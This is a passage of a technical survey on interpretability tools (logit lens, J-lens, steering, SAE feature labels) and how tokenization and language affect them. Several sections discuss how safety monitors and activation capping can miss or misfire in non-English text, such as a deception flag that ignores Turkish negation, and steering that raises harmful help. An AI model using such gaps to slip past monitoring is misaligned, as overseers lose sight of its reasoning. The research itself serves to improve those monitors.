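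If the model does select its words in English, an English readout is accurate. Missing tokens could still contribute to that readout if the model relies more on English when its vocabulary has no whole-word token in the other language.

If the middle layers hold shared concepts, English can come first without the vector containing anything English. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first measures how strongly it represents the concept of a flower, and the second is negative for English and positive for Chinese. English dominated training, so the row for *flower* has the larger first number:

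| Token | Row | Middle layer: (2, 0) | Later layer: (2, 1) | Last layer: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *flower* | (3, −1) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 花 | (2, 3) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| byte E8 | (0.5, 3) | 1 | 4 | 7 |

In the middle layer, *flower* is the top token even though the language number is zero. If the vocabulary includes 花, the Chinese token ranks above the English one in the later layer. If it has only the byte E8, the Chinese token doesn't rank first until the last layer, because the byte's row contains little information about flowers. The model's vectors are the same in both cases, so English stays on top longer only because of the vocabulary.

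The vocabulary could also make a model seem to work in English when it is working in the language of the text. Suppose a model reading Finnish combines the pieces of a word into one vector, but the vocabulary has no single token for that word. If translations have similar vectors, the whole-word token that matches best may be the English translation. The tokens for the pieces of the Finnish word might score well only when the model is about to write them.

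Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the middle-layer vectors line up with tokens of any kind. Their measure, token energy, compares a vector's average squared cosine with the token rows to the same average among the rows themselves:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w}\,\cos^2(u_w,\,h)}{\operatorname{mean}_{w,w'}\,\cos^2(u_w,\,u_{w'})}$$

In the 70B model, $E$ stayed at around 20% while the readout was mainly English, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English. So when English was strongest in the readout, most of the vector had little to do with the next token. This favours the shared-concept account over simple translation into English, although a low $E$ can't show what the rest of the vector encoded.

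### Tests that change the model's vectors

A readout can show only which tokens a vector resembles. Researchers find out what the model uses by copying vectors from one run into another and seeing what changes.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate "book" into Italian and the other to translate "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Copying in the early layers changed nothing. From layer 12, the model wrote the Italian word for lemon, and from about layer 17 it wrote the Italian word for book. The vector at that position encoded the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

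They then averaged the vectors for the same concept across prompts in five different languages, none of them English, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. If a vector is a concept part plus a language part, averaging leaves the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The model translated a concept better from a vector averaged across languages than from a single language's vector. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the translation worse. Averaging over different prompts in the same language pair didn't help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The result held in several other models, including Aya.

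This is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple nouns, but weaker evidence against the model working internally in English. If a model turned every input word into English first, the vectors from German, Russian and Spanish would all contain the same English word, and averaging them would work just as well.

A model trained without English is a better test of whether a shared space needs English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. As in their models trained with English, the middle layers had the most features active across languages. So a shared space doesn't require English, although a model trained mostly on English may still have one that is biased towards English.

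Schut and colleagues infer a stronger English bias from their steering results. They added directions for topics such as *animal* to the models' vectors, and directions taken from English sentences usually worked better than directions taken from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were shared, all languages should work equally well. But models handle English best, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a shared direction. Dumas and colleagues got better results by averaging across languages, which suggests that estimates from a single language are noisy.

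The most recent test, by Qian and Scherrer (2026) in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separates the choice of English from the content. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. As a control, they copied a vector from a successful prompt about a different sentence. If the control works equally well, the vector is supplying something other than the sentence's content.

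In Gemma-3-4B, when the successful prompt asked for English, both vectors switched the output to English at about layer 16. Only from layer 17 did the matching vector do better than the control. A reading-comprehension task gave the same result. Copying the matching vector gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the control stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Other target languages usually took effect later:

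| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The changes were more gradual in Llama, so its stages overlap more than the table suggests.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start with English by default and settle on the output language later. That would explain why an English word appears as soon as the content becomes readable. However, the vectors that produced the early switch came from prompts asking for English. This shows that a model can select English early, without any content, but it is less direct evidence that a prompt asking for Hindi goes through an English stage.

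The evidence fits the view that models use concepts shared across languages, with a bias towards English, better than the view that they translate word for word. An English word in a readout is therefore a reasonable clue to the concept, but it doesn't show that the model has put the concept into English. The strength of the bias varies between models, and most of the evidence concerns common words.

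### A Turkish verb and an Amharic letter

Most of these tests used short dictionary words. Languages such as Turkish pack much more into a word. *Aldatmayacaklarını söylediler* means "they said that they would not deceive", and everything after "they said" is in the first word. Suppose a tokenizer cuts that word into its meaningful parts, which is more than most tokenizers manage:

| Piece | Contribution |
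|---|---|
| *aldat* | deceive |
| *ma* | not |
| *yacak* | will |
| *ları* | they |
| *nı* | marks the clause as the object of "said" |

Before the model writes this word, the logit lens would at best rank *aldat* first, because that is the next token. The J-lens also takes later tokens into account, so *ma* might appear further down the list. But *ma* is a poor name for negation because it also turns verbs into nouns, so *aldatma* can mean either "deception" or "don't deceive". After other vowels, the same negative ending is *me*, which has a different row.

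A monitor that flags the Turkish stem *aldat* ("deceive") would also flag a promise not to deceive. An English token list doesn't show what *not* applies to either, but a reader who sees *not* at least knows that something is negated.

None of the lens studies described here measured whether a readout captures such endings. Wendler and colleagues included Estonian, and Trinley and colleagues included both Estonian and Finnish. These languages have many case endings, but both studies tested translations of single words. Schut and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore differences in tense, so *want* counted as an exact match for the Dutch *wilde* ("wanted"). These studies therefore can't show whether a monitor would distinguish a plan from a past action, or a threat from its denial, in a language that expresses the difference with an ending.

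Readouts are also hard to interpret in scripts that a tokenizer breaks into bytes. The Amharic verb ማታለል ("to deceive") begins with the letter ማ, which UTF-8 stores as E1 88 9B. If the letter has no token, the model has to write E1 first, so a readout near the output should rank E1 at the top. That byte isn't a readable character on its own, and it doesn't even identify the script, because letters in Burmese, Georgian and Khmer also begin with E1. Adding 88 narrows the choice to 64 code points, all in the Ethiopic script, but the logit lens would rank 88 at the top only after the model had written E1.

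For scripts like the one used for Amharic, layers further from the output may be easier to read than those closest to it. A middle-layer readout for an Amharic word might contain *deceive*, which would be much more useful than a readout from the last layers. This requires the model to represent the Amharic word well, which depends on training data as well as tokenization.

One figure in Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* omits strings that could not be rendered, which makes it easier to read. A monitor that did the same would hide the tokens a model needs to write Amharic, and users would have no sign that anything was missing. Showing the byte values would at least let users see that those tokens were present.

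### Exchanging Spanish for French

The text used to fit a J-lens can determine whether it returns *London* or 伦敦. English words in its readouts are therefore weak evidence about which language the model is using, unless researchers also try a lens fitted on other text.

The J-lens can also show a model's information about the language of a text, as when *Spanish* appears while the model reads Spanish. To test what this information does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the *Spanish* and *French* directions. They measured how much of a vector lay along each direction, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The swap changed the model's answers to questions about the language, but not the language it wrote in.

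So the model appears to use one representation to answer questions about the language and something else to keep writing in it. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that copying a single vector rarely switched a model between closely related languages. Copying the vector switched the output between Swedish and Norwegian in at most 12% of cases, and between Ukrainian and Russian in at most 8%. This explanation also fits the results of Harrasse and colleagues, who could change a model's output language by altering a small group of features in the last layers.

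A token readout can correctly identify the language of a text without showing what makes the model write in that language. A monitor that looked for the token *French* to predict a switch to French could therefore miss the switch.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Similar readouts can also hide differences between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the "assistant axis", the direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from the other characters it can play. They computed it separately in 31 languages by taking Qwen3-32B's average vector when it answered normally and subtracting its average vector when it was playing a role.

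The axes differed considerably from the English axis. Their cosine similarity to it, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Sampling noise explains only a little of this, since axes from two separate runs had similarities of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

Yet the J-lens gave most of the axes almost the same description. When the researchers broke each axis down into token directions, the first direction chosen was *recommendations* or *policies* in 26 languages, and *activities*, *actions* or *subsidies* in four more. These English words fit a helpful assistant reasonably well, but they are too general to show how the axes differ. A reader who saw only the top word could easily conclude that the model has one assistant persona in every language.

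The similarity to English was higher for languages with a larger share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive (rank correlation 0.774). The length of the axis correlated even more strongly with that share (0.904). Both trends remained when Yoo and colleagues controlled for how many tokens each language needs, which suggests that training data explains them better than tokenization does. However, Common Crawl is only a rough guide to the data Qwen's developers used, and nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts.

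Chinese is the main exception. It has plenty of text online, but its axis is unlike the others, with a similarity of only 0.621 to English, and is the longest of all 31. Here the J-lens did show a difference, with *adherence* appearing at the assistant end. The researchers suggest that the Chinese persona may involve more rule-following, perhaps because of how the model handles politically sensitive topics.

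The differences affect safety tools that developers calibrate in English. One such tool, activation capping, pushes a model back towards the assistant persona when its vectors fall below a threshold on the axis. The model's normal state was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the tool would intervene in those languages even when nothing was wrong.

Yoo and colleagues also steered the model as it responded to harmful requests that told it to play an amoral character. Across nine languages, it gave clear and useful help 51.1% of the time without steering. Strong steering towards the assistant persona reduced this to 22.9%. When they steered away from the persona, each language's own axis increased harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. That difference is small given how far apart some of the axes are, so the English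 axis still captures much of what affects this behaviour.

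## Steering with vocabulary vectors

Researchers can use a token's direction to both read and change a model's internal vectors. If replacing the *spider* direction with the *ant* direction changes a model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, the model was using the concept, which a readout alone can't show. A safety team could also use such edits to suppress an unwanted concept. But these directions exist only for tokens, so a concept that a lens can't name may also be hard to edit.

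### Adding, removing and exchanging

Let $h$ be a residual-stream vector and $v_w$ the direction of token $w$ at the same layer. Steering along the token adds a multiple of its direction, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_w$$

Ablation removes whatever part of $h$ lies along the direction, where $\hat v_w$ is $v_w$ scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat v_w)\,\hat v_w$$

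An exchange in lens coordinates works out how much of two tokens, $s$ and $t$, the vector contains, and swaps the amounts:

$$V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,],\qquad c = V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c)-c\bigr)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two coefficients $c$ that best fit $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of $h$ outside the span of the two directions stays the same.

Suppose *spider* has the direction (1, 0, 0) and *ant* has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector (4.6, 0.8, 2) is then 4 times the *spider* direction plus the *ant* direction, with a remainder of (0, 0, 2).

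| Edit | New vector | Score for *spider* | Score for *ant* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 0.8, 2) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Add 2 × *ant* | (5.8, 2.4, 2) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Ablate *spider* | (0, 0.8, 2) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Exchange the two | (3.4, 3.2, 2) | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The directions for *spider* and *ant* overlap, so editing one concept affects the other. Adding *ant* also raises the score for *spider*, which remains the highest, and ablating *spider* removes most of the score for *ant*. Exchanging the two reverses their scores.

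In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made this exchange in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step, exchanging the hidden concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Plain steering also works well for making a model say a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added each word's J-lens vector about halfway through 19 models. In 18 of them, 92–100% of the words became the top prediction. The test ranked only 1,500 candidate words, though, and added the vector at every position from the sixteenth onward.

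### Words with a token that still resist editing

A word can have its own token and still lack a usable direction. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested exchanging one word for another in Gemma-3-4B, using only single-token words. They edited one vector, at the word's position, and compared the result with copying in the whole vector from a prompt that contained the new word.

| Task | J-lens exchange | Copying the whole vector |
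|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Antonyms | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 88% |

Directions from the logit lens scored at most 7% on the last two tasks. Copying the vector worked, so it contained the information, but neither lens had a direction that captured it.

Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked many of the antonym and translation words poorly even at the words' own positions. At layer 4, a typical one ranked around 200th. Words with more dictionary meanings tended to rank lower (*flat* has 24, *decorative* has one). The researchers attribute this to the averaging in the J-lens, which keeps only a word's consistent effects across contexts. This fits Ostrow and colleagues' prediction that concepts with inconsistent effects would partly cancel out.

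The best direction also depends on the purpose of the edit. When Zahedi and colleagues steered Gemma to output a chosen word, the logit-lens direction worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onward, while the J-lens direction needed layers 22–30. J-lens steering succeeded at middle depths in the 19-model study, but the results may not conflict, because Zahedi and colleagues edited only the last position and made the word compete with the whole vocabulary.

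Gurnee and colleagues also found that success varied widely by kind of word. Swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, on questions about topics such as capitals and languages. Swapping number words failed in all 48 trials at normal strength. Failures were more common where the original word's direction was weak before the edit. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of its vectors that the J-lens reads, or may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

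### Tchaikovsky and Beethoven

When a name has no token, researchers can try steering with the direction of its first piece or with a template vector built from passages leading up to the name. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it answered "Russian". Swapping the template vectors for *Tchaikovsky* and *Beethoven* changed the answer to "German". The reverse swap of template vectors also worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens directions of the first pieces, *tch* and *beeth*, did not turn "Russian" into "German".

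The fragment probably fails because the direction for *tch* affects whether the model writes those letters, while the facts about the composer are associated with his whole name. The model isn't about to write the name at this point, so making its first letters more or less likely has little effect on the answer.

The same researchers tested 112 pairs of hidden concepts, of which 53 had single-token names and 59 had longer ones. They counted how often the model's answer changed to match the swap. J-lens vectors succeeded much less often on multi-token names, while template vectors succeeded about equally often at every length. On single-token names, template vectors did slightly better than J-lens vectors in this test and slightly worse on a separate set of 50 prompts.

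The difference between short and long names is more reliable than any trend among the long ones. The 59 pairs with long names are split across lengths of two, three and four tokens, which leaves about 20 pairs per length. With 20 pairs, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%.

A template could also change the answer because it already contains some of that answer. For example, passages leading up to *Tchaikovsky* may mention Russia, so his template might carry that information too. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this problem with single-token J-lens vectors, but not with templates. Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the hidden concept's vector wasn't just carrying the answer.

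### Exchanging phrases with Concept Lens

Concept Lens gets its vector for a phrase from the model's processing of that phrase, so it can also edit concepts such as *black hole*. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang paired prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different hidden concepts. They removed one prompt's concept from its vectors, added the other prompt's concept and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. Testing each pair in both directions gave 2,400 trials per model.

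They counted an exchange as clean if the partner's answer entered the model's ten likeliest next tokens and the original answer dropped out. The table gives the share of clean exchanges, using the J-lens version of the method:

| Model | Remove and add | Add only | Remove only | Template vectors | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
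| Qwen3-14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

These concepts each span multiple tokens, so the results are good evidence that researchers can edit a concept that has no token of its own. But the researchers supplied both concepts, so the results don't test the harder task of finding the right name. Reaching the top ten is also easier than becoming the model's answer.

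As expected, removing a concept rarely produced the partner's answer, but it pushed the original answer out of the top ten in 57–70% of trials, compared with 3–10% for random directions. This suppression may be the more relevant result for a safety team that wants to block a concept.

The poor performance of template vectors conflicts with their success in the 112-pair test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original answer stayed in the top ten in 81% of template exchanges, so the edit usually failed to remove the old concept. Gong, Huang and Wang used different models from Gurnee and colleagues, and they intervened at fixed layers instead of editing the whole middle band of layers. Either difference could explain the conflict.

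### Treating a word as an ordered set of vectors

Concept Lens needs to run the model on each phrase. Averaging a phrase's token vectors would take less compute, but it would give *black hole* and *hole black* the same vector.

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, keep the order. They represent a word as a matrix with one column for each token's row in the unembedding matrix:

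$$W = \bigl(\,u(w_1)\;\;u(w_2)\;\;\dots\;\;u(w_k)\,\bigr)$$

One example is *admit*, which Gemma 2 splits into *ad* and *mit*. The Spanish word *mitad* ("half") consists of the same two tokens in the opposite order.

To compare two words $A$ and $B$, they match the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on:

$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_A,k_B)} a_j^{\top} M\, b_j}{\sqrt{k_A\,k_B}}$$

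The matrix $M$ serves the same purpose as whitening in the template lens. Suppose that, after this adjustment, *black*, *hole* and *coffee* have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then *black hole* scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1 with itself and 0 with *hole black*. It scores 0.5 with *black coffee*, which is still too high for two unrelated things.

Matching by position also works poorly for words with prefixes. If a tokenizer splits *dishonest* into *dis* and *honest*, the formula compares the word *honest* with *dis* instead of with the matching second piece. This would happen often in languages such as Zulu, which put many prefixes before a stem.

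In mathematics, a frame of this kind is an ordered set of linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Valois and colleagues tested whether the token vectors within each word are independent, using Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that links words with the same meaning across languages. Under 1% of its entries are single tokens in most models. Across the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families, over 99% of words had independent token vectors. Entries of five or more tokens, mostly compounds and expressions, had them less often, especially in Phi 3.

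This test is weaker than the percentage suggests. Token vectors have thousands of dimensions, so almost any three or four different ones would be linearly independent, even if the model never treated them as a word. The clearest way for a word to fail is to contain repeated tokens. The Hindi word धोखा becomes twelve tokens when split into bytes, but only seven are different, so their vectors can't be independent. Words split into bytes are therefore among the least likely to qualify as frames, even though they most need a better representation.

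Valois and colleagues build a *concept frame* from a set of words that share a meaning. They pad the matrices of shorter words with zeros, add all the words' matrices together, and find the closest matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. Subtracting one concept frame from another gives a contrast, such as *woman* minus *man*.

They then use concept frames to guide the model's writing. At each step they take the model's $k$ likeliest next tokens and choose the one that best matches the concept:

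$$x_{\text{next}} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{i \le k}\; \rho(S, H_i)$$

Here $S$ is the concept frame, and $H_i$ contains the last few vectors the model would produce if it continued with candidate $i$. If the candidates after "I like" were *beef*, *football* and *fruits*, a frame for *vegetarian* would select *fruits*. This method controls the output but leaves the internal vectors unchanged, so it is not steering in the sense of the edits above.

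The researchers used the method to look for gender bias. When describing women, Llama 3.1 8B emphasized biological traits if guided towards *woman* and away from *male*, and leadership and social standing if guided the opposite way. Without guidance, text from Llama 3.1 70B drifted towards *man*. Guidance partly countered this drift, and did so more with a larger $k$, although a large $k$ can make the text incoherent.

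The researchers repeated the gender test in the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports. On the 70B model, steering had a much stronger effect in Hindi and Thai, the only two non-European languages, than in the others. On the 8B model, the average effect was similar in most languages but varied more in Hindi and Thai, perhaps because the model is weaker in them. The comparison can't separate the effects of tokenization from those of training data. The researchers measured the effect with the same score that the method maximizes, so a strong effect doesn't mean that readers would notice a difference. The journal version, *The Frame Representation Hypothesis*, adds a fourth model family, Qwen-2-VL.

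### Removing a list of ethical words

Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. The trained model did better on honesty tests, even though nobody asked for a reflection in them, and words such as *ethical*, *honestly* and *truth* became more prominent in its J-lens readouts. To find out why the training had made the model more honest, they tried ablating many tokens at once.

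For each of two benchmarks, the researchers took the tokens that had become most prominent and kept those on a hand-picked list of words about ethics, reflection and thinking. They ablated these tokens' directions in both the original and the trained model. The scores measure dishonesty, so lower is better:

| Benchmark | Tokens ablated | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
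|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated software bugs | 176 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-play | 63 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Ablation reduced the trained model's lead over the original on the fabrication benchmark from 0.18 to 0.03, so single-token words were enough to account for most of what training had changed.

On the deception benchmark, the trained model kept about three quarters of its advantage over the original model when both were ablated, with its lead falling from 0.33 to 0.25. The trained model's own score worsened from 0.05 to 0.23, a loss equal to about half the improvement from training, but ablation also made the original model worse.

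Some of that remaining advantage could come from concepts with no single token, such as *conflict of interest*. It could equally come from single-token words that the hand-picked list left out, or from changes that the J-lens doesn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating it with template vectors for phrases would test more directly whether multi-token concepts were responsible.

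### English vectors on text in other languages

A vector for an English word can sometimes change a model's answer in another language. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). When they swapped the vectors for the English words *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, the answer became 长 ("long").

They also found model components that could make this possible. One transcoder feature responds to the concept of water in several languages together with common French words, and promotes *eau* and fragments beginning with *ea*. If an edit changes the shared concept before such features act, the features could carry the change into the output language.

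The English-to-French exchanges by Zahedi and colleagues almost never worked, but exchanges between English antonyms failed too. The more likely problem is that the J-lens had poor directions for those words, so the French result isn't strong evidence against English vectors. Both tests concern Chinese or French output, and it is unclear whether English vectors would work on Amharic or Odia.

Ablating a concept may be harder than exchanging it for another, because one concept can have strong directions in several languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a lens to a model listening to English recordings with English prompts. Among the top readouts that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese, and *music* appeared alongside its Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian equivalents. Ablating only the English token's direction would leave the parts of the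 other directions that don't overlap with it.

Other multilingual steering studies address different questions. Schut and colleagues found that topic directions worked best when derived from English, but they derived them from whole sentences, not from the vocabulary. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the language a model writes in. This worked between Chinese and Spanish without involving English, but in Qwen 3.5-27B, steering towards English worked much better than steering towards Chinese. Gurnee and colleagues' exchange of *Spanish* for *French* did not change the output language.

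### Directions built from examples

Researchers can avoid the vocabulary altogether by running the model on examples with and without a concept and subtracting the average vectors:

$$d = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

This formula doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits a concept's name, or on whether the concept has a name. For example, awareness of being in an evaluation has no single-token name in English. Researchers built a direction for it from pairs of prompts that presented the same content either as a test or as an ordinary conversation. When they steered Claude Opus 4.6 along this direction, the J-lens scores for *fictional* and *simulation* rose on all six sets of evaluation prompts, and steering the opposite way lowered them.

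In a further experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, token directions affected the model's answers much more than the rest of its vector did. The researchers recorded the vector just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a sum of 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part contained only 6–7% of the variance. But when they tried to replace an item the model had chosen from a category, such as sports, with another, swapping the token part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, even at equal size.

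But in the comparison condition, swapping the items' own J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials, so these items had usable token directions. For a concept without such a direction, more of the effect might come from the part that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

Directions built from examples also have weaknesses. Someone has to think of the concept and find suitable examples, and the direction will include any other difference between the two sets of examples, such as tone or topic. The direction may also change with the language of the examples, as Yoo and colleagues found with the assistant axis.

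## Feature dictionaries and their labels across languages and scripts

Tokenization affects both the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns and the labels they get. Researchers label these features after training, so nobody has to think of a concept first, as they must when building a direction from examples. An SAE could therefore, in principle, find a concept that has no token and that no researcher had in mind.

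### From vectors to features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, write them as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training makes the copy $\hat h$ as accurate as possible while keeping only a few features active. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B have about 131,000 features per layer, with at most 32 active at a time.

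The SAE processes each token position separately. If the tokenizer splits धोखा ("deception") into three pieces, the SAE produces three lists of active features. The model has read the whole word only when it reaches the last piece, so a feature for deception might appear in the third list but not in the first two.

Standard SAE training also gives every token position equal weight. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that SAEs favour surface-level features because they learn to reproduce the vectors of individual tokens. This bias could be worse in languages such as Odia, whose words are split into many tokens, because most of the positions an SAE learns to reproduce would be in the middle of words.

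### Two sources of labels

Researchers can label a feature by what activates it or by what it makes the model write. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared both approaches. In the usual method, which they call MaxAct, a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. In their alternative, VocabProj, the language model gets the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. The scores come from applying the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction $d_i$:

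$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

This is the logit lens applied to a feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows both kinds of evidence side by side on a page from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

Labels based on the text that activates a feature can differ usefully from labels based on the tokens it promotes. One feature was active mainly on text about business competition but promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as *trade war* and *bidding war*, which neither source would have suggested alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reviewed 100 features by hand and found that the two labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the labels complemented each other or the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the concept.

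To test whether labels predict a feature's effect, the researchers amplified the feature, then gave a language model the label and had it pick the resulting text from three options. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, the model picked correctly 49.2% of the time with MaxAct labels and 56.5% with VocabProj labels, against 33% for guessing. MaxAct labels were usually better for predicting which sentences would activate a feature.

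VocabProj inherits the single-token limit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that it can describe only features that vocabulary tokens can express. The labelling model can partly overcome this limit by combining tokens, but it would have much less information to use if a feature promoted the separate bytes of an Amharic letter.

MaxAct labels can contain any words, but they depend on which texts the researchers searched. If most of those texts are in English, the strongest examples will usually be English too. A feature for something rare in those texts may never activate on them and so look dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after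 the start-of-text marker was enough.

### Features that follow a token

An SAE learns from internal vectors, while Sparse Readout Prism breaks down the rows of the unembedding matrix. SAE features therefore don't have to match tokens, but some do. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes features that were active only on apostrophes, full stops, line breaks or the word *the*. There were separate apostrophe features for words like *they'll* and words like *don't*.

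Estimates of how common single-token features are depend heavily on the definition. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), single tokens activated 76% of features, and the other 24% were more interesting semantically. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition, based on the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly. One token had to fill at least 60% of those places and begin a new word, and the second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below the highest.

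In GPT-2 Small, 364 features met all three conditions. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but they divide by the number of features in one layer. The share across all 12 layers is about 0.12%. Without the condition that the token begin a word, the count rises to 4,227, so most features tied to one token respond to something other than a whole word. Many of these are presumably word fragments, although the count would also include punctuation.

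These features are less of a problem for someone reading the middle layers, at least in this model, because 91% of the 364 were in the earliest layer. Their labels are also fairly accurate, since 64% of their Neuronpedia labels contained the token, compared with 8% for other features. But when a feature responds to a fragment, even a correct label such as "the letters *ort*" doesn't help anyone find a concept.

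*Tokenized SAEs* also reports that the most common tokens each get their own feature, while rarer tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning. An SAE trained mostly on English would therefore probably give common English words their own features and make words or fragments from other languages share. The SAE could fail to distinguish those words even if the tokenizer keeps them whole and the model represents them well. The SAE's training text is therefore a third possible cause of uneven coverage, besides the tokenizer and the model's training data.

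### Serbian in two alphabets

Researchers can change the tokens in a Serbian text without changing its words, because Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and software can convert between the two without losing information. The word for deception, for example, is *obmana* in Latin letters and *обмана* in Cyrillic.

Karne, in *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), ran 30 sentences in both alphabets through five Gemma 3 models and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The overlap between two sets of features, $A$ and $B$, is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

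$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The features for the same sentence written in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Paraphrases within one alphabet averaged 0.54, so changing every letter altered the features no more than changing some of the words did. Overlap between the alphabets rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

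A few months later, in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Karne tested whether feature labels also hold across languages. The study used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and was paired with a paraphrase that native speakers had checked and an unrelated sentence of similar length. The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features per layer.

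| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Alphabet | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
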